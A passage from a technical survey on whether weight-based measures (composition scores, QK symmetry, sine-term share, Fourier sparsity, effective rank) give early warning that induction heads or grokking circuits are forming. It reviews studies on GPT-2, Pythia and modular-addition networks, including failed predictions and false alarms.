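The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The forum post *formalizing composition* expands the numerator to show what the score depends on:

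$$\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i^2\, \tau_j^2\, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2.$$

The later head has singular values $\sigma_i$ and key directions $v_i$, and the earlier head has singular values $\tau_j$ and output directions $u_j$. The score is high when the earlier head's strongest output directions align with the later head's strongest key directions. It falls if the key directions rotate away from the earlier head's output, a change that does not appear in a single matrix's spectrum.

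The score lies between 0 and 1, but few pairs of heads could get close to 1. If both heads have 64 equal singular values and their directions match perfectly, the score is 0.125. Random directions in a model as wide as Pythia-160M give a score of about 0.036, regardless of the singular values. For well-matched heads, the score can also rise just because their spectra become more concentrated.

The post also describes a different denominator, proposed by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, which is the largest value the numerator could take with the same two sets of singular values. Perfectly matched heads then score 1 if their directions also rank in the same order of strength. But this makes the random baseline depend on the spectra, and for the two heads with equal singular values it is 0.29. Anyone tracking either version across checkpoints should therefore recompute the random baseline and the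 maximum at each one.

Li tested the original score on three induction heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410M. For each induction head, Li ranked all the heads in earlier layers by how strongly they composed with it. The model's main previous-token head came first every time, out of 60 to 176 candidates. The link between the previous-token head and the induction heads is therefore clearly visible in the weights, although the six results are not independent, because the three induction heads in each model share one previous-token head.

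This test starts from induction heads that Li had already identified. Someone who didn't know which heads to look at would have to compare every pair of heads in different layers, which is 70,656 pairs in Pythia-410M. Many of those pairs could score highly for reasons unrelated to induction. A high score also doesn't show what the later head does with the information it reads.

### A trace that imitates prefix matching

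Olsson and colleagues built a more specific test, which measures whether the link makes a head look for matching tokens. For each head in the second layer or later, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on an example text. For each earlier head $k$, measure the average attention it pays to the previous token, $p_k$.
2. For each earlier head, compute the matrix $W_E^T W_{QK} W_{OV}^{k} W_E$. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the amount by which a current token $a$ raises the attention score of a position into which head $k$ has copied token $b$.
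3. Multiply each matrix by $p_k$ and add them all together.
4. Take the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries and also of the eigenvalues.

In one formula,

$$T = \operatorname{Tr}\Bigl(\sum_k p_k\, W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{k}\, W_E\Bigr).$$

The diagonal entries are the cases where $a$ and $b$ are the same token. If the earlier head attends to the previous token, a large positive trace means that the later head favours positions just after a copy of the current token, which is called prefix matching.

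The team plotted the trace across the 200 snapshots of each small model with more than one layer. It correlated well with the behavioural prefix-matching score. They used the trace to check that score rather than to determine when the heads formed, and they don't give figures for whether the trace or the score rose first.

The trace depends on data, because the first step needs attention patterns on real text. This also affects its timing. Suppose an earlier head's matrix has a constant trace of 100 while its attention to the previous token rises from 0.05 to 0.9. Its contribution to $T$ then rises from 5 to 90, although nothing in the later head has changed. An apparent early warning could therefore come from the previous-token head's measured behaviour. To avoid this, researchers would need to estimate $p_k$ from the weights as well, for example by calculating how a head's scores depend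 on distance.

The trace also responds to changes in training settings. The team reduced weight decay at step 4,750, or about 5 billion tokens, and the curves bend at that point. The phase change had ended by about 3 billion tokens, so the bend is unrelated to induction heads forming. The trace is sensitive to such changes because it is taken of a product of several weight matrices. If the four attention matrices and the embedding, which appears twice, all shrank by 1 per cent, the trace would fall by about 6 per cent with no change in what the head matches. Dividing the trace by the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values, as in the copying measure, would remove this effect.

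A head that does no matching can still have a large trace. If every entry of the combined matrix were the same positive number, the trace would be large, but the head would raise the scores of all positions equally, and the softmax would cancel the change. Subtracting each row's mean before taking the trace would fix this.

The trace will also miss some induction heads, because it covers only the simplest route, in which the query comes straight from the token embedding. GPT-2's alternative circuit, which passes on the position of the earlier copy, may have no previous-token head to produce a high trace.

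Even in two-layer models, one-token matching is only part of what induction heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this in a comment published with the paper. Redwood replaced the induction head's attention scores with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss difference from removing the head. Adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10 per cent. The equivalent replacement for the previous-token head recovered 99 per cent, so that head is much closer to its textbook description.

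### Symmetry in the QK product

Another group of tests uses a single head's QK product, without reference to other heads. These tests split the product $M$ into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, as Jamil and Kapadia did with attention scores:

$$M_S = \frac{M + M^T}{2}, \qquad M_A = \frac{M - M^T}{2}.$$

The symmetric part gives two vectors the same score in either order, which suits a head that compares tokens for similarity. The antisymmetric part makes the score depend on their order, as we might expect in a head that attends to the previous position.

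Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the balance with a symmetry score:

$$s = \frac{\lVert M_S \rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}.$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. (The definition in the paper has an extra factor of 2, but this contradicts its stated range of −1 to 1.)

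The paper's theory links the score to what the model has to predict. Each training update to the QK product is a weighted sum of outer products $x_i x_j^T$, where token $j$ helps predict token $i$. A model that fills in masked tokens can use each token of a pair to predict the other, so the updates tend to be symmetric if the two predictions benefit about equally. A model that predicts the next token uses only earlier tokens to predict later ones, so its updates are one-sided. The theory predicts that next-token training will make a few columns of the QK product grow much larger than the rest.

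Saponati and colleagues found both patterns in pretrained models. Models that use context from both sides, such as BERT, had more symmetric QK products than the next-token models GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, which had more dominant columns. They also trained 12-layer models of both kinds and tracked the scores, which started near zero. The QK products became more symmetric during training in the masked-token models. In the next-token models, they stayed mostly non-symmetric, with strongly antisymmetric ones in the middle layers.

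The symmetry score therefore changes during training for reasons largely unrelated to any one circuit. Saponati and colleagues computed it for whole layers and didn't examine what individual heads did, so their results don't show whether it also changes when an induction head forms.

### A failed prediction about induction heads

Li applied the same split to individual heads, using two measures:

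$$f = \frac{\lVert M_A \rVert_F}{\lVert M \rVert_F}, \qquad D = \frac{\sum_i |\operatorname{Im} \lambda_i|}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The antisymmetric fraction $f$ contains the same information as the symmetry score, since $s = 1 - 2f^2$. It is about 0.707 for a random matrix. The directionality $D$ is the eigenvalue measure with a random baseline of about 0.61. It is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one, but in between it can differ a lot from $f$:

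| Matrix | Eigenvalues | $f$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $+\sqrt{3}$ and $-\sqrt{3}$ | 0.45 | 0 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $+i\sqrt{3}$ and $-i\sqrt{3}$ | 0.89 | 1 |

Both matrices have singular values of 3 and 1, so no rank measure could tell them apart.

Across GPT-2's 144 heads, those with higher induction scores tended to have a lower antisymmetric fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.50. The correlation was −0.59 for duplicate-token heads and +0.47 for previous-token heads. The induction result contradicts Li's prediction, made before the analysis, that induction heads would be directional. The copying score was unrelated to any of these QK measures, as we would expect for a property of the OV circuit.

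Li's explanation is that the previous-token head has already handled position, so the induction head only has to compare content. That is plausible, but K-composition alone wouldn't make the QK product symmetric. If a head's queries read the current token from one set of directions and its keys read the preceding token from a set orthogonal to the first, $f$ is exactly 0.707, the same as for a random matrix. The small model of Muşat and colleagues has this arrangement, and Scherlis describes something similar in Redwood's models. A lower $f$ requires queries and keys to read overlapping directions. GPT-2's induction heads perhaps do this because they also compare the tokens themselves.

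The antisymmetric part still matters in some of these heads. When Li removed it from one of GPT-2's main induction heads, the loss on an induction task rose from 0.21 to 1.77. Removing it from the main previous-token head raised the loss by about 50 per cent, the second-largest rise among the model's best-known induction components. Removing it from two other well-known induction heads hardly changed the loss. None of Li's spectral measures predicted which heads depended on their antisymmetric part. On ordinary text, the symmetric part mattered much more. Removing it from each head in turn raised the loss by a total of 2.60, compared with 0.39 for the antisymmetric part.

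### The signature depends on how a model encodes position

Li then compared previous-token heads in seven pretrained models, which encode position in three ways. GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which reduces attention scores more at greater distances between tokens. Pythia and Llama 3 use rotary encoding. In each model, Li took the five heads that attended most to the previous token and ranked their directionality among all the model's heads.

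| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile of $D$ for the top five previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 79 |

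The two groups of models don't overlap, and this remained true when Li used the top one, three or ten heads. With three rotary models out of seven, a perfect separation in this direction would occur by chance 1 time in 35. Head dimension doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-410M all have 64 dimensions per head. But only one model uses ALiBi, and only one rotates every dimension.

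The mechanism makes sense. With learned position vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching the vectors of neighbouring positions, which is a comparison of content. ALiBi keeps position out of the QK product. A rotary head has to use rotations, which leave complex eigenvalues in the product.

The previous-token heads in the rotary models stand out because they have changed less than the others. Their directionality is still close to 0.61, about the value for an untrained head, while the median head in these models has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A monitor for departures from the random baseline would therefore flag most other heads in Pythia and miss the previous-token heads.

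Directionality is also only a moderate guide to which heads are previous-token heads. When a previous-token head was paired at random with another head, it had the higher directionality 72 per cent of the time in Pythia-410M and 80 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. In the models with learned positions or ALiBi, correlations across all heads were misleading. Directionality added positive information about previous-token attention in three of those four models, even though their strongest previous-token heads ranked low. The clear separation in the table therefore depends on first finding the strongest heads by running the model on data.

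For rotary models, Li used a more direct measure, the share of a head's rotary interaction that lies in the sine term, which the plain QK product leaves out. This term makes the score differ between tokens the same distance ahead and behind. Li removed the term from one head at a time. In all three rotary models, induction suffered most when the head was one of the top two previous-token heads. The loss roughly quadrupled in Pythia-410M, doubled in Pythia-1.4B (from 0.56 to 1.11) and tripled in Llama 3 (from 0.30 to 0.91). For 92 to 99 per cent of heads, removing the term changed the loss by less than 0.01.

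### Twenty-two checkpoints of two Pythia models

Li measured 22 public checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000, to see when these signs appear. Li identified each model's main previous-token head at the end of training and traced it back through the earlier checkpoints.

Up to about 0.5 billion tokens, every measure stayed at its random baseline, including the K-composition between the future previous-token head and the future induction heads. The previous-token head then formed quickly in both models, with its average attention to the previous token rising from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, its sine-term share rose from the 3rd or 4th percentile of all heads to between the 90th and 99th. Induction, in-context learning and K-composition followed in the same window, between about 1 and 4 billion tokens.

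Li concludes that neither the weight signature nor the behaviour comes first at this checkpoint spacing, but the behaviour seems to have started rising first. By step 512, the head was already giving more than a third of its attention to the previous token, while its sine-term share was still among the lowest in the model. The later jump in the head's percentile exaggerates how much its share changed. The share was 0.500 at the start of training and only 0.578 at the end, but that small change was enough to overtake most other heads.

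Median directionality fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and to 0.453 in the other. Most of this drop came after the circuit had formed, as the number of training tokens grew a hundredfold. The contrast between previous-token heads and other heads in the final rotary models therefore comes largely from changes in the other heads. This contrast helps to find a previous-token head in a finished model, but it couldn't have shown in advance that one would form.

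Li had also asked in advance whether a head's spectrum could show that it would later become the previous-token head. It could not. At step 512, ranking heads from highest to lowest sine-term share would have put the right head near the bottom.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a circuit-specific weight signature gives early warning, but it covers only two models from one family and follows one previous-token head in each. Li tracked directionality rather than effective or stable rank, so the singular values of these heads could have changed earlier. The most important interval also falls between two public checkpoints, so repeating the analysis on the retrained Pythia-160M would help show whether K-composition rises before induction does.

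### Blocking the expected signature

Li next trained small models that couldn't use a circuit's usual signature, to test whether the circuit needs it. The models had two attention-only layers with four heads each. Every training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, so the model had to look back at what had followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The rule determined the next token 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the token was random.

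Li trained some models without an added penalty. For others, Li added a penalty to the loss that pushed the QK products to be symmetric or, in rotary models, removed the sine term. Both penalties worked almost completely, with the antisymmetric fraction ending below 0.01 and the sine-term share at 0.000. Li trained five models in each condition, each with a different random seed.

| Position encoding | Constraint | Steps until the circuit formed | Relative to no constraint |
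|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors | none | 600 | |
| Learned vectors | symmetric QK product | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
| Rotary | none | 940 | |
| Rotary | symmetric QK product | about 1,560 | 1.66 times |
| Rotary | no sine term | about 1,300 | about 1.4 times |

Every constraint delayed the circuit, but all the models eventually formed strong previous-token and induction heads and performed as well as the task allows. Every run with symmetric QK products was slower than every unconstrained run with the same position encoding, so these delays are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five seeds.

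The models attended to the previous token in other ways. In rotary models with symmetric QK products, the sine term still distinguished earlier tokens from later ones, and the previous-token head's sine-term share was 0.52. Without the sine term, a rotary head gives the same positional score to the tokens one place before and after. But a next-token model can't attend to later tokens, so a score that peaks at a distance of one in both directions still picks out the previous token.

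Symmetric initialisation can speed up training. Saponati and colleagues initialised masked-token models with symmetric QK products but didn't force the products to stay symmetric. Four-layer models reached the ordinary models' final loss in 26 to 73 per cent fewer epochs, depending on the dataset, and 12-layer models did so in 0 to 35 per cent fewer. Symmetry therefore hurt Li's models because of next-token prediction and the particular task, as well as the strict penalty.

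The main risk of monitoring for one expected signature is a false negative. In the models trained without a sine term, the full induction circuit formed, but a monitor for a high sine-term share would have missed the previous-token heads. A missing signature shows that a circuit is absent only if we know the model has no other way to build it.

Such a monitor, if calibrated on small models, could also test for the wrong pattern in large ones. In Li's small models with learned position vectors, the circuit formed fastest through antisymmetric matching, but the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have the more symmetric, content-like profile.

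Ordinary training doesn't penalise the usual solution, so a signature calibrated on similar models may still be useful. It is more likely to fail if training discourages that solution, even by accident. In Li's small models, avoiding the sine term took only about 40 per cent more steps. Li also reports from a companion study that encouraging the symmetric solution, rather than banning the antisymmetric one, reduced the delay factor from 2.9 to 1.3.

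A more robust monitor would measure how a head's attention score varies with distance, whichever part of the weights produces the pattern. In Li's rotary models, the previous-token head's score always peaked one token back, with or without a constraint, so tracking the score at each distance would have found the head in every condition. But Li's curves for pretrained models are averages over real text, so a data-free version would first have to estimate the head's typical inputs from the weights.

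## Reading the modular-addition circuit from its weights

Small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime are a cleaner test of weight-based signals than language models, because researchers know the finished algorithm and can look for it at every checkpoint. These networks also show grokking, meaning they generalise long after memorising their training data. For thousands of steps, the network gets the training examples right and nearly all others wrong, which leaves plenty of time for an early sign of generalisation to appear in the weights. Periodic structure appears in the weights during that time, but it also appears in networks that never generalise.

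### Addition as rotation

Adding two numbers modulo $P$ means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by $P$, so 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles.

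For a frequency $k$, each unit corresponds to an angle of $w = 2\pi k/P$. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine them:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score of

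$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b) \cos wc + \sin w(a+b) \sin wc,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the network uses angles of 257.1° and 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which belong to 102.9°, the angle for 2. Step 3 then gives these scores:

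| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency separates the right answer from its neighbours by only 0.38, but all three together separate it by 3.5. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of its 56 frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

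This structure is visible in the weights after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of weights, one for each number, as a sum of waves. Waves at the five frequencies approximate the matrix $W_L$, which maps the feed-forward neurons to the logits, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine direction, so $W_L$ has a rank of about 10. Its singular values could show that there are ten directions but not that they are waves. Shuffling the rows of $W_L$ would destroy the waves without changing the singular values.

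### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues trained their model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. They divided the main run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (up to 9,400) and cleanup (up to 14,000). Each epoch was a single training step. The test loss dropped only during cleanup.

To see what happened before then, they used progress measures, which change steadily while a network builds a capability that seems to appear suddenly. Two of these require running the network on data. The restricted loss is computed with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task on its own. The excluded loss is computed on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead of memorisation.

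The other two measures are computed from the weights alone. The first is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components of the embedding matrix and of $W_L$, which is 0 if every frequency is equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate. The second is the sum of the squared weights.

| Measure | Needs data | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | yes | high | flat | drops suddenly |
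| Restricted loss | yes | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | yes | falls | rises | levels off |
| Fourier sparsity (Gini) | no | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | no | not described | falls | falls sharply |

The measures that need data give the clearer warning. Mehendale and Chopra found the same order in 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97. The restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and the excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before that point.

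Fourier sparsity, measured by the Gini coefficient, rises late because it depends on the whole matrix, including the weights that memorise training examples. Those weights are spread across all frequencies and keep the coefficient low until weight decay removes them. The restricted loss avoids this problem because it is computed after removing the frequencies the circuit doesn't use.

The weight norm is less dependable, because it can rise or fall. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network whose norm was still growing when its test loss fell sharply. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, while the norm rose continuously.

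### Looking for a known mechanism

Measuring sparsity in the Fourier basis makes sense only if there is a reason to expect waves. Nanda and colleagues had already decoded the algorithm when they defined their measures, and they took the five key frequencies from the finished network. Other runs used different frequencies. The Gini coefficient can be computed without knowing which frequencies matter, but using it this way still assumes that the circuit consists of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes the related objection that earlier theory started from the Fourier basis instead of explaining why training should find it. These measures therefore detect a mechanism that someone has already specified, and a researcher studying an unfamiliar circuit would not know which basis to use.

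Even with the right basis, the embedding's Gini coefficient can miss the circuit. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the coefficient ended between 0.19 and 0.26. In the varied models they trained with weight decay, it was between 0.55 and 0.80. A threshold low enough to include all the weight-decay models would still have missed all six dropout models, although each had a test accuracy of at least about 99.6 per cent. In the three models with more dropout, the expected cosine waves still explained 86 to 89 per cent of the variation in the logits.

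A threshold also depends on the architecture. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the embedding's energy in a transformer that had generalised, but only about 75 per cent in two fully connected networks. Measuring each neuron separately helps to handle such differences. He, Wang and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons in their network used a single frequency, and that together they used all 11 available. The full matrix's energy could therefore look evenly spread across frequencies even though every neuron had specialised.

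They also showed that the frequency a neuron will use can be predicted from the initial weights. The winning frequency tends to start out large, with its input and output waves already close to the right alignment. But the proof assumes small initial weights, a quadratic activation function and training on every pair. Because the network trains on every pair, there is no delayed generalisation to predict. Nanda and colleagues say their measures cannot predict when a network will generalise.

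### Alarms in networks that never generalise

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a per-neuron measure could give early warning. Their Fourier inverse participation ratio (IPR) scales each neuron's Fourier components to a total squared size of 1, then adds up their fourth powers:

$$\text{Fourier IPR} = \sum_f |\hat{w}(f)|^4.$$

A single wave scores 1/2, because the transform splits it equally between two mirror-image frequencies. Weights without structure score about 0.02 to 0.03. Mehendale and Chopra applied the same formula to the transformer's embedding.

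They took a baseline from the start of each run and raised an alarm when the measure exceeded the baseline's mean by three standard deviations. They counted a network as generalising once its test accuracy reached 95 per cent. For comparison, they used seven transformers that memorised the training data but never reached that accuracy in the time allowed, and five fully connected networks trained on randomly shuffled answers.

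| Network | Length of baseline (steps) | Early alarms in networks that generalised | Alarms in networks that didn't | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| Transformer | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Transformer | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Fully connected | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| Fully connected | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
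| Fully connected | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |

The measure has no value as a forecast of generalisation, because the alarm went off in every run, including the 12 comparison runs. Without those runs, the measure would have looked perfect. In the fully connected networks, the lead is also an artefact. The alarm nearly always went off as soon as the baseline ended, so the baseline and the lead add up to 12,500 steps, which is about when these networks generalised. Any quantity that rises steadily from the start would produce the same pattern.

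Nanda and colleagues trained networks that could have exposed this problem. Some of their transformers were trained on only 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs and never generalised in 40,000 epochs, but the paper reports final sparsity only for models that generalised. They also checked the excluded loss in a run without weight decay, in which the network didn't generalise and the excluded loss didn't rise. The excluded loss therefore has better evidence of specificity than the Fourier IPR, though that evidence comes from a single run.

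The choice of negative control matters too. Six of the seven comparison transformers had weaker weight decay, which changes the weights directly, and only one had the same settings as the networks that generalised. Four of the seven also ended with a test accuracy of 8 to 13 per cent, well above the 1 per cent expected by chance, so they may have needed more training. Prakash and Martin also found that generalisation can collapse late in training, so a network that succeeds at one checkpoint may fail at a later one.

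Trying many measures also risks finding one that may have worked only by chance. Mehendale and Chopra tested 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the fully connected networks. Only one gave an early alarm in every network that generalised and no alarm in the others. It used the size of the gradient, which requires data to compute, and false alarms returned when they made the baseline shorter or longer. They treat the result as exploratory.

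### A circuit that the network can't yet use

Some of the false alarms may have detected a real but incomplete circuit. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked for a relation between the phases of each neuron's waves, meaning the positions of their peaks:

$$\phi_{out} = \phi_a + \phi_b.$$

For example, at frequency 1, a neuron that responds most strongly to $a = 3$ and $b = 5$ should most favour the answer 8. Swaroop trained fully connected networks modulo 97, some on data that included wrong answers. The relation held almost exactly for neurons whose weights formed a clear wave, even in networks that never generalised.

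Swaroop then read each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with clean waves that matched them. When 30 per cent of the training answers were wrong, the original networks scored 0.40 per cent on unseen pairs and the rebuilt ones scored 95.8 per cent. When the training answers were correct, the original networks scored zero just after they finished memorising, and the rebuilt ones scored 85 per cent. The same procedure gave only chance accuracy on random weights, so clean waves alone do not explain these scores.

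Rebuilding the networks still removes many of their flaws. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases, accuracy just after memorisation was only 37 to 63 per cent, depending on how many training answers were wrong. The method also fails for networks with tanh activations, whose phases follow the relation only up to a half-turn. These networks reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8 per cent.

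This could explain the alarms in Mehendale and Chopra's seven transformers, which trained on correct sums. Those alarms might not be false for someone who wants to know what a network has learned rather than how well it performs. This explanation can't account for the alarms in networks trained on shuffled answers, because there was no addition rule to learn.

### Other group operations

Addition modulo a prime is an example of a group, a set with an operation for combining its elements that can always be undone. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the Fourier algorithm to any finite group. It replaces waves with representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency.

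Their main network learned to combine the 120 permutations of five items. Its embeddings used only two representations, which together take up 17 of 120 dimensions. The network learned the "sign" representation around epoch 250 and the "standard" one around epoch 50,000. The sign shows only whether a permutation is even or odd, so it rules out just half of the possible answers. A monitor that flagged any representation would have gone off nearly 50,000 epochs before the network learned the standard one. The representations and their order also varied between runs, so a monitor would have to track all of them.

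Researchers don't agree on the right basis for this task either. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studies networks trained on permutations of five or six items and describes their neurons in terms of subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. A subgroup divides the full group into equal-sized blocks called cosets, and almost every neuron's input was nearly constant within each block. This description would give a different sparsity measure from the one based on representations.

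*Learning words in groups* (2025) finds grokking on longer expressions too, such as $aba^{-1}$. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes a group of 21 elements for which the network has to learn 3 by 3 matrices. These tasks would allow a broader test of weight-based measures, as long as some of the networks fail to generalise.

### Tasks outside arithmetic

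Simpler measures don't require decoding the network's algorithm first. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Merrill and colleagues, who found that the weights contributing to a network's output become sparser as grokking begins. This finding doesn't show that sparsity increases before grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* also objects that the measure comes without a theory of why generalisation is delayed.

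*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tests the weight norm on sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits among many. Changing the learning rate fourfold changed the time to generalisation about fourfold, but changed the norm at which the network generalised by only about 3 per cent. Someone who knew that norm could watch the network approach it. But that norm depends on the weight decay and, for parity, on the amount of training data, so they would need an earlier run with matching settings.

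The task closest to language modelling is predicting repeated stretches of random tokens, which Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to do. The loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed when the model saw fresh data at every step, but with only 512 training sequences, the model memorised them first and generalised later. Nanda and colleagues plotted only the losses for this task. Tracking K-composition and the OV eigenvalues between memorisation and generalisation would test the weight signals on the induction circuit itself, and models trained on too little data to generalise could serve as negative controls.

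## Whether rank falls before or after grokking

A fall in the rank of a network's weights could predict generalisation only if it came first. Researchers have timed the fall most closely in transformers trained on modular addition, where it starts when test accuracy is already rising and is steepest after the network has generalised.

In earlier studies, rank and test accuracy often changed at about the same time, which fits three explanations. Falling rank could cause generalisation, for instance if weight decay pushes the network towards compact solutions that happen to generalise. It could precede generalisation without causing it. Or it could be a consequence of generalisation, with weight decay removing weights that the network no longer needs. If falling rank is a cause, forcing the rank down early should bring generalisation forward, and keeping it high should delay generalisation.

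### Timing in 29 transformers

Mehendale and Chopra designed their experiments to separate these explanations. They saved a checkpoint of each transformer every 250 steps and counted a network as having generalised when it reached 95 per cent test accuracy. All 29 networks that generalised had memorised their training data by step 250, but they generalised anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. This wide spread makes it easy to see whether the rank follows memorisation or generalisation.

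They tracked the effective rank of $W_{in}$, the matrix through which the feed-forward layer reads the residual stream, and found that it falls twice. The first fall comes from weight decay, not generalisation. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the initial random values have shrunk to 2 per cent of their original size. This shrinkage alone lowers the effective rank to about 60 per cent of its starting value. Someone who saw only this curve could easily mistake the first fall for an early sign of generalisation.

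On average, the second fall in rank was steepest 905 steps after the network generalised, however late it generalised. The correlation between the two times was 0.99. Mehendale and Chopra defined this measure on the first 15 training runs, and 15 new runs then gave a similar lag of 850 steps.

Rank began its second fall when test accuracy averaged 34 per cent, 1,888 steps before accuracy reached 95 per cent. Whether rank falls before grokking therefore depends on the accuracy level used to date grokking. In 28 of the 29 networks, the fall did not begin until accuracy had first reached 10 per cent.

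From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by about 60 per cent in networks that generalised and by 15 to 23 per cent in seven that only memorised. The most useful comparison is with the one failed network that had the same settings as the successful ones, where the effective rank fell by 15 per cent. At step 5,000, before any network had generalised, 75 singular directions of its $W_{in}$ held 99 per cent of the total squared singular values, compared with an average of 73.5 in the networks that later generalised. By step 15,000 the count was 81 in this network and 22 in those that had already generalised. The count therefore barely distinguished the failed network from the others until they had generalised, although this comparison rests on a single failed run.

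### Counting the directions a network uses

Effective rank includes directions that no longer affect the network's outputs. To count the ones that do, researchers often delete the weakest singular directions of a matrix until test accuracy drops. This can undercount them, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

Suppose the correct answer beats the best wrong answer by a margin of 0.1. Deleting some directions reduces the margin by 0.3, so the prediction becomes wrong. If further training raises the margin to 0.5, the prediction stays correct after the same deletion. The directions now look unnecessary, although they still add 0.3 to the margin.

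Mehendale and Chopra therefore also count the smallest number of directions, $k$, that keeps the outputs within 10 per cent:

$$\lVert f_k - f \rVert_F \le 0.1\, \lVert f \rVert_F.$$

Here $f$ contains the network's outputs on all test inputs, and $f_k$ contains the outputs when one matrix keeps only its $k$ strongest directions. The two counts gave very different results for their fully connected networks, which have 128 directions in the first layer and generalise at about step 12,600:

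| Step | Median margin | Directions that keep 99 per cent of accuracy | Directions that keep outputs within 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

The accuracy count shows the solution shrinking to half the available directions, while the output count shows it using nearly all of them throughout. The output count stays high because these networks are trained to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, a target with equal strength at every frequency. Leaving out even one frequency changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or 14 per cent, which exceeds the limit.

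In the transformers, the outputs came to depend on fewer directions. Depending on the matrix, the count was 27 to 53 at 3,000 steps before generalisation, 11 to 17 at generalisation, and 9 to 14 at 3,000 steps after it.

| Event in the transformers | Average step relative to 95 per cent test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss has fallen halfway | −1,966 |
| Effective rank of $W_{in}$ starts its second fall | −1,888 |
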